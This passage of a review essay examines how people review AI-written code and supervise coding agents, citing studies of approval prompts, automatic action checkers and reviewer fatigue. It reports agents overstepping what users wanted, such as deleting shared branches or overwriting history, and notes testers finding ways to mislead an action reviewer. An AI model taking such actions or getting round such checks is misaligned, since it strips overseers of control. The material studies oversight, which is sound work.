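Suppose one class runs from 9:00 to 10:00 and the next from 10:00 to 11:00. They don't overlap, so the function should leave them separate. The agent's code merges them into one class from 9:00 to 11:00 because the second starts when the first ends. The code gives the right answer for classes that overlap and for classes with a gap between them, so a test exposes the error only if one class starts exactly when the other ends. One participant in 12 fixed the error.

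In another task, the agent ignored refunds when it totalled members' charges, and 9 of 12 participants fixed that. Most people know that a refund should reduce a bill, so they have an obvious case to try. The 39 percent is an average over six such defects, and a different six defects could have given a very different figure.

A programmer who writes the comparison by hand has to choose between `<` and `<=`, and may then think about what happens when one class ends as another begins. A reviewer sees the operator the agent already chose, on a line that looks like any other. But programmers also make this mistake in their own code, and nobody in the experiment wrote the six functions without the agent, so the experiment can't show whether the participants would have left fewer errors by writing the code themselves.

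### Whether failures make reviewers more careful

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues cautiously suggest that a failure makes people check more carefully and that the effect fades after a single success.

Participants who had not yet met a visible failure in the round fixed 39 percent of silent defects. Those who had met one, and then had a correct task before the silent defect, fixed 9 percent. If the extra care prompted by a visible failure had simply worn off, their rate should have fallen back to about 39 percent, so the numbers fit that explanation poorly. Only six people contributed to the 9 percent figure, and chance may account for much of the difference, although it remained after the researchers adjusted for how hard each task was.

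The improvement between rounds is better supported. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often. By the second round they had seen their earlier results, and one participant who had unexpectedly failed a task began to suspect a trap. Developers seldom get such prompt and complete feedback on the changes they approve. Practice may also have helped participants improve.

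Professional reviewers might do better than these participants, who were 25 years old on average and mostly rated their Python as intermediate. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects and the six beginners 17 percent. Experience with coding agents made no difference. Reviewing could be harder in ordinary work if silent defects are rarer there. A third of the study's tasks had one, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But at least one participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more when the stakes were high.

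### What the author of a change knows

An author knows why the code is the way it is. Someone who sets a program to retry a failed payment three times may have chosen three because a fourth attempt makes the bank block the card. The author may also remember dropping a simpler design because it was too slow. Little of this appears in the finished code. A reviewer who wonders why the limit is three can ask the author, who can explain it or admit it was a guess.

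When an agent writes the code, there may be nobody who can tell the reviewer why it was written that way. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes a developer who said that an author can now answer criticism with "I don't know why the AI did that". Authors may take criticism less personally, but the reviewer still has no explanation. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. In 38 percent of the substantive answers about how communication changes, respondents described having to reconstruct missing intent and context.

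A reviewer can question the agent, and a record of its session may show what it tried and abandoned. But the agent's explanation is also generated text and needs checking. If the agent misread the brief, its explanation and tests may repeat the mistake. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some participants asked the agent to check its own work, which gave them no independent judgment. Another participant accepted code after understanding "the expected output but not all of the implementation".

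This disadvantage varies a great deal. A developer who plans a change in detail and tells the agent how to build it knows the reasons for the main decisions, while one who types a single sentence and forwards the result knows hardly any. Code written by people can also end up with no one to explain it, because its author has left the company or forgotten their reasoning.

Authors can also miss errors because they know the code well. Someone who is sure what a line is meant to do may not notice what it does, which is one reason teams ask a second person to review. A team has both the author's knowledge and a fresh look when a person writes the code and an AI reviews it. If an agent writes the code and a person reviews it, the team still has the fresh look, but possibly nobody who understands why the code works as it does.

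### How reviewers sort AI-written changes

Reviewers say they ask for more before they start reviewing AI-written code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, two-thirds wanted an AI-written pull request to pass its tests before they would review it, 57 percent wanted a clear description of its purpose, and 42 percent wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19 percent said they applied the same entry criteria regardless of the author.

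Respondents' most common reason for postponing or skipping an AI-written request was a vague or generic AI-generated description, which 65 percent chose. About half also put off very large requests that the submitter had not divided up, and requests that changed the software's behaviour without adding tests. In each case, the submitter left the reviewer work that an author would normally do.

Respondents also rated how likely they would be to accept various kinds of change without further explanation if all the tests passed. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely":

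| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The gap is widest for restructured code, which its author claims will behave exactly as before. Tests can confirm this only for the behaviour they cover, so for the rest a reviewer depends on the author having thought about what else might change. Few respondents would accept security-sensitive code without an explanation, whoever wrote it.

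These answers probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the AI version of the question always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation. In the same survey, 44 percent of respondents also said they would block an AI-written request if some doubt remained, compared with 19 percent for a human-written one (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Plausible Is Not Enough*).

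People may not act as strictly as they say they would. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision labeled as written by either a human or an AI. The label made no reliable difference. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, regardless of the label. If that holds in ordinary review, telling reviewers that an agent wrote the code will help less than giving them smaller and simpler changes.

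### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

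| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The whole company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many developers acted as reviewers. Applied to that volume, the shares in the table imply that people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout and approved about twice as many changes without comment.

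Despite the lighter reviewing, the merge rate stayed roughly stable, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against the prediction that quality would collapse once people stopped reading most of the code closely.

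Revert rates are weak evidence that quality stayed the same. Teams usually revert a change when it causes a serious problem soon after release. The defect in the class schedule would more likely lead to a complaint some weeks later and a one-character fix, which would not count as a revert. He et al. estimate that bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6 while all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8, but they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired AI-written code or older problems. AI review also expanded as human review declined, so it may have caught defects that people no longer looked for.

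The doubling also overstates what AI contributed. He and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.46, based on comparing developers with their own earlier output and adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Some of their other methods gave smaller estimates. The company had many new code bases and set no limit on AI spending, so most firms would probably gain less.

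### Faster merging and longer discussions

Open-source data seem to conflict on whether people review AI-written code more or less closely. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* finds that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Yet according to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without any explicit review. Although contributors with little ownership of the code know it least, projects approved their requests faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

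Reviewers could approve many AI-written changes with little scrutiny and still argue at length over the rest. A study that counts only review conversations leaves out the changes nobody discussed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, but that requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. People may also give agents more of the small, well-defined tasks that need little review.

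A few prolific contributors can affect these averages. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that had no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor. The rate fell below 30 percent for the paper's "fleet operators", who presumably run many agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so habit or the kind of work explains some of the difference.

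The rate of defects in agents' code matters as much as how well people review it. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran automatic code checkers on programs by people and by three AI models. In Python, the checkers flagged more problems in the human-written programs than in those of two models, but fewer than in those of the third. The models are now old, and many of the flags were for minor faults such as unused function inputs, so the comparison gives little reason to assume that either people or current agents write code with fewer serious errors.

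### The case for letting agents write first

The best argument for having agents write code and people review it is that this produces more software. A person who must write every line before an AI checks it gives up most of the speed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, going back to having people write the code would change how developers produce nine-tenths of their pull requests.

Developers could also use some of the time they save to check code more carefully. If a developer who used to finish 20 changes a month now finishes 29, in line with the 1.46 estimate, they could set aside a quarter of each month for extra tests and closer reading and still finish about 22. In April 2026, the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or about $19 per pull request. That is probably far less than the labour cost of writing a typical change by hand, though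 it excludes other AI tools and the time people took to direct and review the agents.

Tests strengthen this argument because they can run on every change and boredom doesn't affect them. An automated test with two back-to-back classes would have exposed the wrong symbol that 11 of 12 participants left in place. The same test would also catch the error if a later change reintroduced it, whereas a reviewer who finds it by reading protects the software only once.

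Someone still has to think of the case to test. An agent that wrongly merges touching classes in its code may also write a test that expects them to merge. One respondent to the survey by Rahman and colleagues had begun to review generated tests with "maximum scrutiny" because they could miss important cases while making coverage look perfect. People may therefore add more by deciding what the software must do and writing the awkward test cases before the agent starts than by reading its code afterwards.

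The speed argument is weaker where agents save less time. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in code bases created since 2022, but by only about 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Gəruslu (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, also points out that the gain disappears once checking and correcting an agent's work takes longer than the agent saved. That column relies mostly on practitioners' blog posts, but the arithmetic is right. A team that maintains an old payment system may save little time by delegating, and could lose a lot if a defect goes unnoticed.

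### No direct comparison of the two roles

No published study appears to have given programmers the same tasks both as authors with an AI reviewer and as reviewers of AI-written code. The claim that code would be safer if people wrote it and AI checked it therefore rests on indirect comparison.

Such a comparison can support either side. Claude Opus 5 missed 28 percent of the known bugs in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, while the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* left 61 percent of the silent defects in place. Taken at face value, these figures mean that code written by a person and reviewed by AI would end up with fewer defects than code written by an agent and reviewed by a person, unless the agent's code started with less than half as many.

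But a team can also have an AI review the agent's code before a person does. If the AI reviewer again misses 28 percent of the defects and the person misses 61 percent of what is left, only 17 percent of the agent's defects remain. The agent could then make up to 1.6 times as many errors as a human author whose code gets only AI review, and no more defects would remain. That margin would shrink if a colleague also reviewed the human author's code. The benchmark's bugs were quite different from the six planted defects. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent and that someone fixes every error they find.

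Some experiments cover part of the question. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people did security-related programming with or without an early AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. A paper by He and colleagues cites a later experiment that found developers had no extra difficulty extending code that AI had helped to write. Neither experiment had an AI check code that a person had written first.

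A direct test would randomly assign programmers either to write code that an AI reviews or to review code that an AI agent writes. The agent would have to make its own errors rather than have defects planted in its code, because a person writing a function from scratch would make different mistakes from the planted ones. Independent experts would use hidden tests to count the defects in each group's finished code. Both groups should get the same hours and task list, so that people working with an agent could choose between finishing more tasks and checking each one more carefully.

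## How people supervise agents at work

A developer can take an hour to review a pull request because the code does nothing until someone merges it. But an agent also runs commands, deletes files and sends data to other computers while it works, so it may do lasting damage before anyone reads the finished change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches, or separate lines of work, from a shared code base.

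Most of the evidence on how people supervise this kind of work comes from companies' usage records and from practitioners' interviews and online posts. The records show how often users clicked "approve" but not whether they read the command first. Practitioners describe what supervising is like but seldom report how many errors people miss.

### Approval prompts

The usual safeguard is a prompt that makes the agent wait for permission. In Claude Code, it works roughly like this:

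1. The developer describes a task, and the agent starts reading files, which needs no permission.
2. When the agent tries to run a command or change a file, the program compares the action with its rules. The action goes ahead if the user has already allowed that kind of action.
3. Otherwise, the program pauses the agent and shows the user what it is about to do.
4. The user approves the action, approves it and tells the program not to ask again about similar ones, or refuses.
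5. The agent continues if the user approves. If the user refuses, the action doesn't run.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. Codex needs approval only for actions that cross the sandbox's boundary, such as using the network, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

An agent that waits for permission can't do damage while the user is away. But its work stops until the user answers, so a user in a hurry has a reason to approve requests without reading them.

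### What approval rates show

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests many users are clicking by reflex. It points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

The approval rate is weak evidence that users are inattentive, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. Boredom can't explain why OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99 percent of the requests it reviews. Users may also reject plans more often because they prefer a different design rather than because they read plans more carefully.

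Users' settings show that many people want fewer permission prompts. In June 2026, about half of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the test was about. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic checker:

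| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

(The 137 and the 110 follow from the totals that Anthropic reports.)

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the checker caught 89 percent. Requiring both to approve every command would have caught 89.6 percent. That would have stopped six more commands than the checker alone, but people would have had to answer every prompt in all 1,053 sessions.

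The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the vigilance decrement, but Mackworth's participants only had to watch, while the prompts interrupted testers during other work. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

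The experiment probably understates how carefully people check when they have something to lose, because the testers were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Even so, testers with more at stake would have had to do several times better than 13.6 percent to match the checker's 89 percent.

### From approving to interrupting

People change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

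Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience, from checking each step beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would make experienced users more like supervisors of partial automation, who must notice problems without being prompted.

The increase in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users are still watching, but many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Some users wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections in about 3 percent of turns. The records don't include how many turns needed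 a correction, so they can't be used to calculate how often users miss errors.

The comparison is also between different people. Someone still using the agent after 750 sessions probably found it reliable early on, and may always have been more willing to let it run. Users who approve each step also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next action.

Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. Claude Code does so more than twice as often on very complex tasks as on very simple ones, and on the very complex ones it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. These questions should help supervisors know when to pay attention and what to think about. But an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask, so supervisors still have to find those errors without its help.

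### When another program gives approval

Both companies now let an automatic checker decide most requests. Anthropic made this the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August 2026. Automatic checking is a further arrangement, in which one automated system checks another and a person steps in only when the two cannot settle a problem.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) describes how OpenAI's version of auto-review handled an illustrative 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. Auto-review therefore reduced the number of prompts to users from 720 to 3.

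Those three prompts are much more likely to matter, because the reviewer has already rejected the action. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so they may judge three suspicious requests better than 720 mostly harmless ones. But they may have been doing something else for hours when a prompt appears, and will have to work out what the agent was trying to do.

Anthropic's checker makes its decision in two stages. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first pass flagged. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

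| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

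A false alarm matters less here than in a car. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, then in 10,000 actions the checker would stop about 8 of the 10 harmful ones and about 40 harmless ones, so only one block in six would be right. A driver would switch off a system that braked for nothing that often, but a blocked agent just tries another approach. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

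An agent and a checker built on similar models may make the same mistakes. To reduce this risk, Anthropic shows the checker only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the agent's explanations can't persuade it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate reviewer also has a different job from the main agent, which has to finish the task and may treat a refusal as an obstacle. Their reviewer denied 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions, but testers found ways to mislead it, and it never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox.

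Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic checker. Users chose their own mode, and another model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the test with planted commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it had earlier conceded that the checker was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request.

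Some designers would also use people's approvals to decide what to automate next. Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the system may be able to handle those actions on its own. This works only if people pay attention when they approve actions. The testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands, so a system that learned from their decisions could classify dangerous commands as safe to automate.

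### What practitioners say about review

Approving commands takes seconds, but someone may still have to review the code afterwards. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied why people think this review is getting worse or more tiring. They collected 31,079 Reddit threads and 7,630 web articles. They searched for the articles with 68 queries, each paired with one that took the opposite view, so that the collection wouldn't favour one side. After removing irrelevant material, they drew a random sample of 3,100 documents from 2025 and 2026.

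A language model labelled the claims in each document three times, once from a neutral position, once looking for harm and once looking for benefits. The researchers then worked by hand to turn the labels into a map of 26 factors and 67 links between them. Several causes of poorer or more tiring review stand out:

- **Too much code.** Agents produce changes faster than people can read them, so reviewers skim. Long periods of heavy reviewing also make people care less about doing it well.
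- **Less time spent coding.** Teams try to keep up by reviewing more and writing less. One developer felt more drained after a few hours of reading AI-generated code than after writing code for twice as long.
- **Polish.** Clean, conventional-looking code makes reviewers less suspicious, even when it contains a subtle bug.
- **Missing reasons.** Reviewers have to reconstruct what the code is for before they can judge whether it is right.

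These causes can reinforce one another. A reviewer who skims one change learns less about the code base and is less prepared for the next. Someone who rarely writes code also gets less practice in the skills that reviewing requires. Reviewers who expect AI-written code to be wrong, however, read it more closely, though more slowly.

Agarwal and colleagues present all this as a theory for others to test. The posts are claims by people who chose to write about the subject, including sellers of review tools, and language models may have written some of the posts. A thousand posts complaining of fatigue show that the complaint is common, but not how many defects fatigue causes.

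In the researchers' data, public projects merged more than half of agents' pull requests without any human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the 14 percent typical of changes written by people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, by contrast, human review became less common over the same period. For 40 percent of agents' changes, the only person who looked was the developer who had started the agent, so those changes had no independent review if that developer counts as the author.

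### Replacing some of the reading with rules

Teams can reduce the review load by deciding what the code must do before an agent writes it. Stolze and Strässle interviewed five software practitioners, from engineer to chief technology officer, for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026). One said that reviewing an agent's work took three to four times as long as generating it.

The same person estimated that he now spent two-thirds of his time refining the specification, the description of what to build. He found that a language model turned a vague specification into weak code, whereas an experienced colleague might question the specification. Others wrote their teams' previously unspoken conventions into files that the agent reads before it starts.

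Several also turned recurring review comments into automatic checks. If a team doesn't want one part of a program to depend on another, for example, it can make the build fail whenever someone adds that dependency. The rule then applies to every change, so people use their judgment to set it before the agent acts, and reviewers don't have to remember to look for violations afterwards.

The people interviewed didn't think rules could replace reviewers. Automated checks often can't assess whether a design will be easy to maintain or whether a compromise makes sense for the business. One person described generated code that worked although nobody understood why. Another thought developers might not need to understand every line of a short-lived prototype, but did need to understand every statement in a database migration.

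Few teams seemed to work this way when Stolze and Strässle surveyed 50 graduates of their institution in late 2025. Thirteen respondents used instruction files for agents, and six used a structured sequence from requirements to design to tasks. Neither the survey nor the interviews measured defects, so they show how some teams adapted but not whether their software improved.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

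Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that better habits alone won't save human oversight, because the work itself wears down the people who do it. Two of them work at the AI company Hugging Face and the third at the research institute Data & Society. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To catch an agent's errors, a person needs to know the subject, understand what the agent is doing and stay alert enough to question it.
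2. People keep these abilities by using them, and an agent takes over much of the work that exercised them.
3. Overseers therefore become less able to step in, especially in rare and difficult cases.
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next agent, careless approvals teach it to produce work that is easy to approve.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the third step an irony of automation. The fourth step is more speculative because it would require developers to train on approvals without checking whether the approved work was good.

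The argument combines fatigue with loss of skill, and the evidence for each is different. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, which looks like fatigue or habit because a session is too short for people to forget how to recognise a dangerous command. For loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on studies of other tasks, such as essay writing with a language model. The fall in detection among Polish colonoscopy doctors is more relevant, but those doctors were using software as a backup, not overseeing an agent. To show that overseeing agents reduces skill, researchers would have to measure the same reviewers over months and compare them with people who kept writing code.

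The remedies also depend on which problem a team has. Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks should help tired reviewers, but practice is a more plausible remedy for lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues propose both, and also suggest prompting overseers to say what evidence would change their mind. Their other suggestions are to group related actions into one review, remove output targets that reward quick approval, and plant known errors to see whether people catch them. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. They propose combining these measures but don't test the combination.

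They also respond to three alternative views. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions and is changing faster than people can adjust. Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often, which gives the first view some support, though nobody knows whether those users catch more errors.

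Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs help, but not that they will solve the problem, which others expect them to do. They argue that people rarely study each detail, and that a fluent explanation can make a wrong action look right. Their argument is weaker against an automatic checker, which doesn't need the person's attention. They recommend automated checks only as a supplement to human review, but in Anthropic's experiment, human review added almost nothing to the checker.

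The last view is that developers will eventually make agents reliable enough to need no oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability yet and that laws already require human oversight of some systems. They add that training on people's preferences may not make agents that reliable, because people tend to prefer agreeable and confident answers even when such answers make them less critical.

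### The reverse centaur

The writer Cory Doctorow objects to making people the backup for automation. He calls a person assisted by a machine a centaur, and a person who serves a machine a reverse centaur. A radiologist who reads a scan and then gets a second opinion from software is a centaur. If the hospital dismisses most of its radiologists and has the rest approve the software's readings at the software's pace, those who remain are reverse centaurs, and they take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

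This objection would still apply if people became better at catching errors, because it concerns who controls the work and who is held responsible for it. After the Tempe crash, for example, investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight only as a contributing factor.

One reply is that some of these jobs are worth having, particularly when the machine takes over work that people dislike. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. On average, respondents said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44 percent of their Claude-assisted work themselves. One found that they liked the result of writing code more than writing it. Others missed writing code, and some feared losing the skills they needed to criticise Claude's code.

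More than half of these engineers said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. They also worked for the company that makes the agent, and they could mostly choose what to hand over and how closely to check it. A warehouse worker or a radiologist with a quota may not have that choice. Whether the job is worth having therefore seems to depend more on whether the supervisor can slow the machine down, reject its output and do some of the work unaided than on who acts first.

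### Giving people back some of the work

A team can keep using agents and still return part of the active role to people. Most commonly, a person decides the design. Anthropic's engineers usually kept high-level thinking and design for themselves, though they expected to hand over more as models improved. A developer could also write the design first and have an agent look for flaws before any coding starts, which would make the agent the backup for the most important decisions. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people are willing to argue about design, but neither the usage records nor the interviews show whether this arrangement produces fewer defects.

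People can also predict the result before they see it. Before opening an agent's code for merging class times, a developer might write down what should happen when one class ends just as the next begins. Comparing that answer with the program's output would expose the silent defect that nearly everyone in the experiment left in place. Fogliato and colleagues tested a version of this with radiologists, who seemed to be misled less by the AI's errors but also to benefit less from its help. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so users might turn off such a step.

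Finally, people can do a share of the tasks without AI, which may reduce their output only a little. If agents multiply a developer's output by 1.46, as He and colleagues estimated for one company, a developer who worked without them one day a week would still produce about 37 percent more than before. But nobody has established how much practice is enough, or whether it keeps reviewers of agents' code alert. The Polish doctors were already doing some colonoscopies without the software, and their detection fell in those examinations.
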